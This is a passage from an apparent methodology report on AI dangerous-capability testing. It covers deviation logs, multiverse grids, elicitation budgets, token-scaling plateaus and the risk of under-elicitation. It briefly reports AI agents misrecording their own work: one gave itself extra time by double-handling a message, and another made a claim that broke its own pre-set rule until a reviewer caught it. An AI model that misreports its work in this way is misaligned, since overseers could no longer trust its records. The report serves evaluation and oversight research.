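Two papers from October 2026 publish the amendments to their registered plans. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), AI agents chose a research question, ran the study and wrote the paper without advice from people. The registered plan was to count five runs and leave out an earlier pilot. After three runs had finished and their results were known, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as one of the five, and cancelled the last run. The pilot had used the same instructions,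 models and settings as the other runs.

All five runs then counted as successes, but one was the pilot, which Fujimura already knew had succeeded, and it replaced a run that might have failed. Including it strengthened the result only slightly, since four successes out of four rule out a true success rate below 47% at the 5% level, and five out of five rule out a rate below 55%. Rubin's objection applies because nobody can know whether Fujimura would have counted a pilot that failed. Since Fujimura reports and explains the deviation, a sceptical reader can drop the pilot and use the four registered runs.

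Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed their plan far more often in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, but the changes weakened their evidence less. They studied whether AI agents give up on a search tool that keeps returning useless results. Most agents recognised that the results were useless but kept searching. The paper lists 20 amendments and six deviations.

The most important amendment replaced the main measure. The registered measure compared how often an agent stopped searching after four or five straight failures with how often it stopped after one or two. But long runs of failures come late in a task, so an agent that stopped at a fixed time and ignored the evidence would also score well. In a simulation, such an agent scored 0.5 when it should have scored zero. The researchers therefore designed a measure that compares agents at the same step, but by then they had seen earlier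 results on the same questions. They registered the new measure, wrote down 19 predictions, and tested it on 300 questions they had never used, where all 19 predictions held.

Applying a revised measure to new data is the best way to repair a plan after seeing results, because the measure can't have been tailored to answers that didn't yet exist. Capability testers can do this by keeping a second set of sealed tasks in reserve. If they have to change how they score a pass after seeing results from the first set, they apply the new rule to the second.

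Another amendment made it easier for Zhang and colleagues to show that a combination of two methods was not much worse than either method alone. Before running those tests, they widened the allowed shortfall from two percentage points to five. The combination passed all 14 tests at five points and would have passed 12 at two. They report both figures, so readers can apply the stricter standard.

The researchers kept the plan in a single append-only document and froze each amendment before the runs it covered. They did not file the plan with an outside registry, so readers have to rely on their account of the order of events.

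### A log for elicitation

A capability test with open prompts needs a clear definition of a deviation. A deviation is a change to something the plan fixes, such as the tasks, scoring, threshold, minimum effort or stopping rules. Changing a prompt during the tuning stage does not count, because the plan calls for it. A team following the specimen plan for the hacking test would try at least 150 set-ups, and if each new prompt counted as a deviation, the few changes that matter would be hard to find.

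The team therefore needs two records. The first is a complete list of runs, which software can keep automatically. For each run, it can store the time, model version, full prompt, scaffold code, token limit, tokens used, tool calls and score. These details can expose errors that people miss. Gringras discarded 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro after finding that an older model had produced them.

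AISI has published a tool that extracts some of this information, described in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). The tool separates facts that software can read directly from a transcript, such as token use and messages from human operators, from a language model's judgments about what an agent was doing. For each judgment, it stores which model made it and the model's answer. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between several models doesn't show that they are right.

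A tester's reasons for changing the plan, and the alternatives the tester rejected, belong in the second record, the deviation log, because transcripts don't contain them. In the invented entry below, the final run of the hacking test is nearly over when the team finds that an automatic update has removed the security flaw that two of the 40 tasks depend on. The model has passed seven of the other 38, and eight passes would trigger safeguards.

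| Field | Example entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 4, 14 May, 16:20 | Software |
| Registered wording | "40 kept sealed for the final score" | Software |
| Proposed change | Restore the flaw in both tasks and run them again | Tester |
| Reason | An update made both tasks impossible; transcripts attached | Tester |
| Results already seen | Seven passes out of 38 | Software |
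| Alternatives | Drop both tasks, or count both as failures | Tester |
| Possible effect on the score | Can only raise it | Tester, checked by the reviewer |
| Approval | Granted before the new runs | Outside reviewer |
| Result without and with the change | Seven passes; eight passes | Software |

Either dropping the two tasks or counting them as failures would sound reasonable, and either would leave the model one pass below the threshold. The log entry therefore has to include the alternatives and the score at the time of the decision.

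The team should need an outside reviewer's approval before making any change that could lower the score. If a change can only raise the score, a log entry is usually enough, because the worst likely outcome is an unnecessary safeguard. An exception is a prompt that raises the score by telling the model where the flaw is, because a pass then no longer shows that the model could have found the flaw itself. During the final run, when the plan allows only repairs, any other change should need the reviewer's approval.

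Testers shouldn't rely on an AI agent to keep the only log of its own work. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent responded again to a message it had already dealt with, and so gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. In one run it caught the error and cancelled the duplicate entry. Fujimura took all the reported times from a separate agent's records.

### Who reads the log

Critics can fairly say that a log of deviations doesn't restrain researchers if nobody reads it. Claesen and colleagues studied researchers who had public plans, badges on their articles and a form for disclosing deviations. The journal didn't review the plans, and most of the researchers still left some deviations undisclosed.

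A log that nobody reads at first can still have some value later. Claesen and colleagues could count undisclosed deviations only because the preregistered plans existed, and investigators could use a log to find out why a test had missed a dangerous capability. But such an investigation would come too late to affect the release. A log can restrain a developer only if someone outside the company reads it before the release decision is made.

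The auditor first looks for runs missing from the list. If the provider's bill shows 70 billion tokens and the listed runs add up to 55 billion, the team has to account for the other 15 billion. A developer testing its own model has no outside bill, so the auditor would need access to the company's internal usage records.

The auditor should next have software compare every run with the plan, which is more reliable than checking a sample. If a team made 300 changes and wrongly left 15 out of the log, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of the 15 about 97% of the time. But if the team hid only one crucial change, the same sample would miss it 80% of the time. Software can check all 300 changes for a different token limit or a missing task.

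Somebody also has to read transcripts, because some errors don't change the settings. In a side experiment, Gringras's scoring software sometimes treated the word "I" in a response as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The gap between two commercial scaffolds was 48 points with this error and 15 after a repair. Gringras found the error only by reading raw answers beside their scores.

There is far too much text for people to read in full. The single AI research task that Pilditch and colleagues examined produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from subordinate agents. AI models will do much of the reading, and Fujimura's study gives some reason to think they can be useful. In that study, a model from a different company reviewed the first draft of each paper in 20 to 73 minutes, with full access to the records.

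In one draft, the research agent claimed that satellite data improved a method for matching wetlands. The planned controls, including scrambled data, had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule for that situation before seeing the results but failed to apply it. The reviewer noticed, and the agent withdrew the claim. A reader with only the paper would not have known that the rule existed.

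Five papers are too few to show how often such a reviewer would miss something, and none of these agents had a product to release. An auditor of capability tests should therefore use a model from a company other than the developer, and have a person check every deviation that could have lowered the score. If nobody has audited the log by the release date, the developer should treat a null result as inconclusive.

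## Reporting results across many settings

A deviation log shows how testers arrived at their final set-up, but not what score another reasonable set-up would have produced. On the fourth view, no single set-up deserves special status, so testers should run every reasonable one and publish all the scores. This keeps the result from depending on a single choice of set-up.

### Two methods from statistics

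Researchers first developed this approach for analysing data. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) re-examined research that had linked women's religiosity to their menstrual cycles. In the first of two studies, with 275 women, single women reported being less religious when fertile, while women in relationships reported being more religious (p = .012). To reach that figure, the original researchers had to make several debatable choices, such as which days to count as fertile and whether to count a woman who is dating one person as single.

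In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every such choice and the reasonable options for each. They form every combination of options, drop those that contradict themselves, and run the same test on each one that remains. In the first study, five choices gave 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. Only seven of the 120 produced a significant result, about as many as expected by chance. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and the results depended heavily on how the analysis classified women who were dating. Steegen and colleagues suggest that future studies ask about relationships more clearly, which would remove that choice.

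They also argue that preregistration does not solve this problem. It stops researchers from choosing among the 120 analyses after seeing the results, but readers still learn the outcome of only one.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) added a standard graph and a statistical test. Their main example was a much-disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They listed 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, leaving out any they considered invalid or redundant. They ran them all and plotted the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 analyses gave significant support to the finding.

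For the statistical test, they shuffled the names among the storms, so that any remaining link between names and deaths was accidental. They reran all 1,728 analyses on the shuffled data, repeated this many times, and checked whether the real curve stood out from the shuffled ones. In the published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), they applied the method to three findings and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

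### A small grid for a capability test

In an invented example, a developer tests how well a model finds security flaws in software. The developer has 50 tasks and will add safeguards if the model passes 20% of them. Each setting combines three choices: one agent or several, with or without a debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs), and 1 million or 10 million tokens per attempt. Of the eight combinations, the developer drops the two that give several agents only 1 million tokens, because the agents would use them up on messages to one another. The developer runs the other six and sorts the scores.

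| Score | Scaffold | Debugger | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | One agent | No | 1 million |
| 10% | One agent | Yes | 1 million |
| 12% | One agent | No | 10 million |
| 14% | Team | No | 10 million |
| 28% | One agent | Yes | 10 million |
| 32% | Team | Yes | 10 million |

The debugger adds only two points when tokens are scarce, but 16 or 18 when they are plentiful. A tester who started from the weakest set-up and changed one thing at a time would have seen gains of two and four points and might have given up. Testing the options together shows that the debugger and the larger token allowance work well in combination.

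The shuffling test has no obvious use here, because the developer isn't comparing two groups, but it could help testers compare a new model with an older one. They would swap the two models' results on randomly chosen tasks, across all settings at once, and see how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

### How far settings move AI scores

Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, in a simulation of 2,430 settings. The settings covered every combination of nine models, three background instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models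 from different companies that all showed anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

The range exaggerates how arbitrary the results are, because some of the nine models may really be more prone to anchoring than others. Someone testing a single model would have 270 settings to consider, and the results might vary less.

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) varied only the harness for each model, meaning the software and settings that put questions to the model and score its answers. Each of 12 open-weight models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration.

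Four models came first under at least one of the 26 configurations. Two of them together won 24, usually by wide margins, and the other two won once each, by one question and by three. The choice of configuration therefore mainly affected which of the top two came first. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to change the winner, in any option order.

The scoring method made the most difference. On average, models answered 60% of the questions correctly under every option order and 40% under every prompt format, but only 31% under every scoring method. In most configurations, software read the answer that the model wrote, but in two it instead took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

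A year earlier, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods cause much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The models' rankings also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, carefully written scoring rules gave results about as stable as the judge's.

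The same cause may explain part of Parupudi's 58-point range, because Parupudi didn't separate wrong answers from answers the software couldn't read. Capability testers should therefore make sure their scoring recognises correct answers before they vary anything else. They still need a grid after improving the scoring. When people checked the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on a set of very hard science questions only 52% did. Neither study tested agents. Changing an agent's tools or scaffold can affect what the model can do as well as how it words an answer.

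Using an AI judge adds some instability of its own. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Yorke kept the answers fixed, gave the judge eight different sets of instructions, and ran each set at least twice. Rerunning the default instructions changed the outcome on 21% of prompts but moved the total score by only about one point, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed the outcome on 42% of prompts and lowered the total by four points.

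Such errors matter more in a dangerous capability test, where one workable attack plan could be significant even if the average barely changes. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative set-ups in advance and repeating each one unchanged. Without repeats, a tester can't tell whether a difference between two settings is real or comes from the judge changing its verdicts.

### Reading the curve from the top

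In the flaw-finding example, an attacker would use the setting in which the model scores 32%, which is above the 20% threshold. It is therefore not reassuring that the median score is 13% or that four of the six settings fall below the threshold. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging as one way to summarise a multiverse, since the average represents a study whose researchers chose among the reasonable options at random. An average suits a question about typical behaviour, but not one about misuse, because an attacker would not choose at random.

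An attacker can also switch between set-ups. Suppose the best single agent solves 14 of the 50 tasks and the team solves 16, but they have only ten of these in common. Someone who tries both and can recognise a working attack will solve 20 tasks, or 40%. Parupudi reports a similar figure, the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one configuration, which is 98% for gemma4-31b. This figure means little for multiple-choice questions. A person guessing independently 26 times among four options would have a 99.9% chance of being right at least once, but wouldn't know which guess was right.

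The highest score also needs the most checking, because flaws in a test can produce it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scaffold made most of the important decisions. Leading models scored 97.5 on it, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring software also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Testers can catch the scaffold problem by running their best scaffold with a much weaker model. If the score hardly drops, the scaffold may be dangerous, but testers have learned little about the model.

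### The best of twenty

Suppose a team tries twenty scaffolds on 50 tasks each, and every scaffold has a true success rate of 30%. The standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score will therefore be about 30 + 1.87 × 6.5 = 42% on average, by luck alone. If a score of 40% triggered safeguards, at least one of the twenty scaffolds would reach it 83% of the time.

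The passes themselves are still genuine, but luck distorts the claim about the rate, namely that this scaffold would pass 42% of similar tasks.

To correct the rate, the team runs the winning scaffold on tasks it has never used. The luck doesn't carry over, so the expected score returns to 30%, and the chance of reaching 40% on 50 new tasks is about 8%. The correction matters even more when a search tries many set-ups on few tasks. The specimen plan for the hacking test tries 150 set-ups on ten tasks each. If all 150 had a true rate of 30%, the best would typically pass seven of its ten tasks.

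Fresh tasks can't correct a bad choice of scaffold, though. If one of the twenty scaffolds has a true success rate of 45% and the others have 30%, at least one weaker scaffold will outscore it about 32% of the time. The team would then run a weaker scaffold on the new tasks, get an accurate score of around 30%, and miss the better one. The team can reduce this risk by taking several finalists into a second round of tuning before it opens the sealed tasks, as the specimen plan does with five.

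*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in practice. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a new version whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They then compared the final score with the model's accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the selection set, and one to five points too high with 256.

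Hu and Tang also tried a smaller check, comparing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the improvement were still off by about six points. A final test set therefore has to contain many questions, none of them used before.

Another approach reuses the same fresh tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the score of the prompt that happened to look best from the score that the same search, with the same budget, would achieve on average on new tasks. After a search, they freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a pool of unused tasks into two parts. For each split, they weight the prompts by their scores on one part and measure the weighted result on the other. They then average the results across all the splits.

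The method's usual weights favor the best prompt too little for a capability test. If two prompts score 30% and 50%, their weights are about 45% and 55%, and the combined score is 41%. An attacker would use the second prompt and score 50%. Capability testers would need to use the method's setting that puts more weight on the highest-scoring prompt.

### What a grid leaves out

A grid contains only the settings that researchers thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) examines a project in which researchers had sorted AI agents' analytical decisions into a fixed list of 21 kinds. Of the 1,120 recorded decisions, 33% did not fit any of them. Gringras listed 29 choices and varied nine of them for an exploratory curve. In a capability test, a missing setting could be the one that elicits the capability, such as a prompt that corrects a fault nobody knew about.

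Testers can build the list from experience instead. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different instructions analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare, while software logged every analysis they tried. The researchers plotted a specification curve of the 4,392 analyses, out of more than 6,000, that passed quality control and an independent review of their methods. A testing team could plot every set-up from an elicitation campaign in the same way. The plot would include ideas nobody had foreseen, but the number of points in each region would depend on what the agents chose to try, so the plot's median would have no clear meaning.

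Costs also rise quickly, because five choices with three options each make 243 set-ups. At the specimen plan's price of $40,000 per final run, testing them all would cost $9.7 million. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample when there are too many combinations. A sample works well for estimating the median but poorly for finding the maximum. If only five of the 243 set-ups reveal the capability, a random sample of 30 misses all five about half the time.

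Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend a smaller grid of the most important choices, selected and registered in advance because deciding which choices are important is itself a researcher degree of freedom. They also recommend reporting combinations that crash or fail to finish. In a capability test, those failures often point to set-ups that need repair, and leaving them out could hide that nobody had tested the most powerful scaffold.

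A developer that wants a low score can also fill the grid with weak settings. Suppose the developer in the flaw-finding example adds six more set-ups with a tiny token allowance, and each scores 4%. The median falls from 13% to 6%, and the share of settings above the threshold halves. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) discusses the same danger in statistics, where adding inferior analyses can make a sound finding look fragile. Reporting the maximum prevents this, because the best set-up still scores 32%. But if the developer left out the debugger instead, the maximum would be 14%. An outside reviewer therefore needs the power to add settings, including the one that worked best on the previous model.

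### Registering the grid, then searching beyond it

Testers can combine a fixed grid with an open search. They could register the grid and its summary rule, as Vaccaro proposes, then run the grid and use the results to write further prompts.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a way to keep results from influencing the choice of settings. AI agents reran the main analyses of 324 finance papers under alternative choices. One agent fixed the grid of alternatives for each paper before any agent had estimated one, and the agents preparing the data were not allowed to test the relationship that the paper was about. A testing institute could likewise have someone with no access to the model's outputs write the grid.

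Like frozen prompts, a registered grid helps testers put equal effort into a new model and an older one. It can also expose faults. If the team with the misformatted hacking prompt had run a second scaffold that accepted the format, somebody would have seen a score of 0 beside a score of 15 and read the transcripts. But if every scaffold had rejected the format, the whole curve would have been flat at zero and looked very robust.

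So a low curve alone shouldn't count as a null result, and the grid should take up only part of the elicitation budget. In the specimen plan, 24 of the 150 set-ups could form a registered grid, leaving 126 for the adaptive search. At ten tasks per set-up and 10 million tokens per attempt, the grid would cost $4,800.

The team would then run both the best registered set-up and the best one from the search on the sealed tasks, and the higher score would decide whether safeguards apply. Taking the higher of two scores inflates the result slightly, but it errs on the side of caution. If the set-up from the search scores much higher, the team's list missed something important, and the team can add that set-up to the grid for the next model.

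## Whether measured capability levels off as effort grows

Testers who fix the elicitation budget in their plan assume that the score will stop rising before the budget runs out. If it does, a low score is fairly good evidence about the model's capability, but a score that is still rising mostly reflects the size of the budget.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model passes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and models A and B each pass 15% with 10 million tokens per attempt. With 5 million tokens, A still passes 15% but B passes only 10%. If doubling the tokens again adds another five points to B's score, anyone who uses twice as many tokens as the testers can bring B to the threshold. A report that gave only the 15% scores would make the models look equally safe.

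Plotting the score against the effort spent, in an effort–performance curve, would show whether measured capability levels off. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure ability, explains that the score at a fixed level of effort is usually enough if the curve flattens early. Testers can also report the score at a "practical plateau", where more effort adds little, but no such point exists if the curve keeps rising.

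### Curves that are still rising

AISI reported in mid-2026 that models kept solving more of its narrow hacking tasks as their token allowance grew. They solved about 8% of the tasks only with at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure probably involves extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite in May would take a person 12 hours.

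McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used a simple method in which models got large token allowances, summarised their earlier work when the record grew too long, and could submit up to 999 answers on the five non-cyber benchmarks. Models received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded in half of the runs on those five benchmarks and in all runs on the two cyber benchmarks.

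| Benchmark | Subject | Token limit per attempt | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | Hacking exercises | 50 million | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Simulated network attack | 100 million | Three of five |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 10 million | All six |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 10 million | Most of the newer ones |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 30 million | Some, depending on feedback |
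| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 5 million | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 10 million | None |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if the last doubling of the allowance added less than 0.3 percentage points, equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. Each model made 71 × 5 = 355 attempts at the hacking exercises, so two late successes were enough for it to count as still improving. FrontierMath had only 60 attempts per model with each kind of feedback, so one late success was enough. A result of "still improving" is therefore weak evidence about any single model, but it is stronger evidence when it holds for every model on a benchmark, as it did for the hacking exercises and TerminalBench.

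A curve can still be rising when the measured gain is small, if the budget grew only slightly. On TerminalBench, evaluators usually allow up to about 7.3 million tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million, an increase of little more than a third, added 1.3 points. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, multiplying the usual budget by 78 added 11.9 points, an average of about 6 points per tenfold increase. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives about one point, so the usual budget already captures nearly everything this method can reach.

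*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work by AISI and the AI security company Irregular, in which success on hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token allowance doubled. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If the rise is steady, that is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens would then report about 17.5%, although the model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million.

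A curve like this has no obvious point at which to stop testing. Individual runs were affordable. They cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total cost rises because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, and because each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the last.

Longer tasks need more tokens, which helps explain the steady rise. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. The pattern held even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. Each increase in the token limit therefore lets agents finish another group of tasks, and a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours,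 with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI has tested this relationship only on hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary considerably around the trend. The trend suggests that the 10 million tokens per attempt in the specimen plan's tuning stage would be enough for many of the plan's hour-long tasks, but perhaps not all.

### METR's flatter curves

METR has found less benefit from extra tokens on its own software tasks. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In its later test of Claude Opus 4.5, four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

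METR now routinely checks whether the model had enough tokens. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process: the team uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix faults, runs each test task six times, and then does this check.

These measurements are imprecise. The time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about two hours and 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every measurement on the same suite similarly. Comparing two budgets on the same tasks is therefore more reliable than the wide interval suggests, but a small improvement could still go unnoticed.

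METR usually draws the whole curve from one set of long runs. For each number of tokens, it treats any run that hasn't finished by then as a failure. METR points out that agents may work differently when they have a higher token limit. An agent with a limit of 32 million tokens may still be exploring at 5 million, when one with a limit of 5 million would already have submitted an answer. Some of METR's curves also jump at the end because the software reminds the model to submit its work before the tokens run out. Rerunning the test with a different limit, as METR did for Opus 4.5, avoids both problems.

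The difference between hacking and software tasks doesn't fully explain the contrast with AISI's results, because Opus 4.5 was one of the six models still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, but METR's tasks also involve plenty of code that an agent can run. The age of the models may explain part of the difference, since AISI's tests include models released up to April 2026. Until someone runs the same models on both sets of tasks with the same scaffold, testers shouldn't assume that a plateau on one set will appear on the other.

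### What has changed since 2023

A few years ago, the main concern was that someone would find a better technique after a model's release. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements in tool use, prompting, scaffolds, training data and choosing among several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

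These estimates came from a review of existing techniques, not from new experiments. Different techniques also helped with different tasks, so multiplying the figures would not give the techniques' combined effect. Still, the estimates showed that a model's abilities at release could be a poor guide to what people would later get it to do.

Developers have since built some of these improvements into their products. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that models in early 2023 had no reasoning setting, while leading models in May 2026 offered adjustable reasoning and could use tools. A more elaborate scaffold now sometimes improves results only a little. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, although Starace's 28-point difference on office-assistant tasks shows that the choice of scaffold can still matter.

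Token limits that once looked generous have become too small. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, published in April 2025, a METR employee said that METR had set its limit of 2 million tokens high enough not to hold models back, but that the limit might be out of date. By November 2025, METR was allowing 16 times as many tokens.

AISI and Irregular also date the change in hacking tests to November 2025. Many earlier models' scores had levelled off quickly because the models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models' scores levelled off early and most later models were still improving at the limit.

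The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons on AISI's hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. But newer models did worse than the ones before them on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

A developer therefore can't assume that a budget large enough for its last model will be large enough for the next. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped completing harder tasks as its budget grows. It is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from those of smaller-budget ones.

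### Why a curve can go flat

A model's score can stop rising with effort before testers reach the model's limit. Suppose they use method m with a growing budget until the score settles at L(m). The limit that matters for safety is the highest L(m) over every method available to someone who might misuse the model. At a true plateau, the testers have reached that limit. At a method plateau, the model would score higher if they switched to another method they know. At a skill plateau, they have exhausted the methods they know, but more skilled testers could get a higher score. A graph of score against tokens looks the same in all three cases.

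Curves also flatten when a test has no tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This sort of plateau is unlikely to mislead anyone about safety, because the score is already high.

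Kang, Gwon and Park give a clear example of a method plateau in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026). They tested two open-weight models on tasks in which an agent tries to demonstrate how serious a known software flaw is. Software verifies 16 possible achievements in each task, and the agent could take up to 2,000 turns. The benchmark's original rule stops a run when the agent declares that it has finished or can't go further. Under that rule, one of the models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ended 93% of its runs early.

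The researchers then changed only how the test was run. On the 21 tasks that a stronger model had fully solved, MiMo reached 32% of the possible achievements under the original rule, counting anything it managed in at least one of three runs. When the software told MiMo to continue after each stop and summarised its earlier work, the figure rose to 53%. Changing when and how the software made those summaries raised it to 67%, so a team that used the original rule would have reported less than half of what the model could do.

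The middle of these three methods produced a convincing plateau in the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gained an average of 1.57 achievements per run between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. The agents' own judgments about which goals were impossible were also unreliable. In the cases Kang and colleagues compared, DeepSeek later reached 11% of the goals it had recorded as impossible, and MiMo 14%.

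MiMo's 67% was also higher than the 58.6% GPT-5.5 had scored on the same tasks with a limit of 300 turns. But MiMo had far more turns and a better method, so the higher score doesn't show that MiMo is more capable.

Splitting the same number of tokens into separate attempts can also raise success above a plateau. In AISI's example, a model succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is enough for 25 of the shorter attempts. If every task had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would solve 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, of the tasks. But if the model could always solve one task in twenty and never the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most with question answering and least with tasks in which the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a command line.

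On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but allowing repeated answers raised the success rate by 14 points when the researchers counted each run's best answer. Models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so someone who can't tell good medical advice from bad would see a smaller gain. A novice asking for help with a biological weapon might have the same difficulty, whereas a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

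METR's 2024 test of o1-preview shows how testers' skill and time can limit a result. METR had about ten days with the model, and small changes to the scaffold substantially improved the model's performance. The test did not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities.

About 70% of the model's failures appeared to be spurious. A METR staff member cautioned that the category was broad and that, with earlier models, a little work had fixed about half of such failures. If a model passed 40 of 100 tasks, 42 of its 60 failures would be spurious at that rate, and fixing half of them would raise its score to 61. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had similar trouble with an early version of o1, which made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output.

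METR could see that more work would help because it had read the failed runs. A team that looked only at the scores might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. AISI notes that evaluators cannot tell from a pass rate alone how much further engineering would improve the score.

Outside testers can make up for some missing skill by asking the developer for help. Before relying on its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR got OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this assurance, which covers only techniques OpenAI already knew about.

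A true plateau is more plausible when several quite different methods level off at the same score. METR's results for Opus 4.5 on software tasks are a reasonable candidate, since two scaffolds gave nearly the same time horizon and a much larger token allowance made little difference. But both scaffolds used the same model without further training. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning revealed hidden abilities that prompting had failed to bring out in some models, so agreement between two scaffolds can't rule out a higher limit.

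### A large effort on an open-weight model

OpenAI tried to find that higher limit by fine-tuning gpt-oss, the model whose weights it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. They trained one version with access to a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another in a coding environment on hacking exercises.

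Both versions still scored below o3, and OpenAI says that the findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

The study is better evidence than a test of the released version alone, because it includes a method that attackers can use on open weights. Its abstract names the training methods but gives no figures for computation or staff time, which would help outsiders compare the effort with an attacker's resources. Outsiders would also need to know whether the scores were still rising when training stopped, because a final score below o3's is more reassuring if scores had already levelled off.

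The comparison also depends on o3 having been tested accurately. OpenAI placed o3 below the "High" threshold, but if testers under-elicited it, a model that scores somewhat worse than o3 could still be above the threshold.

### How results expire

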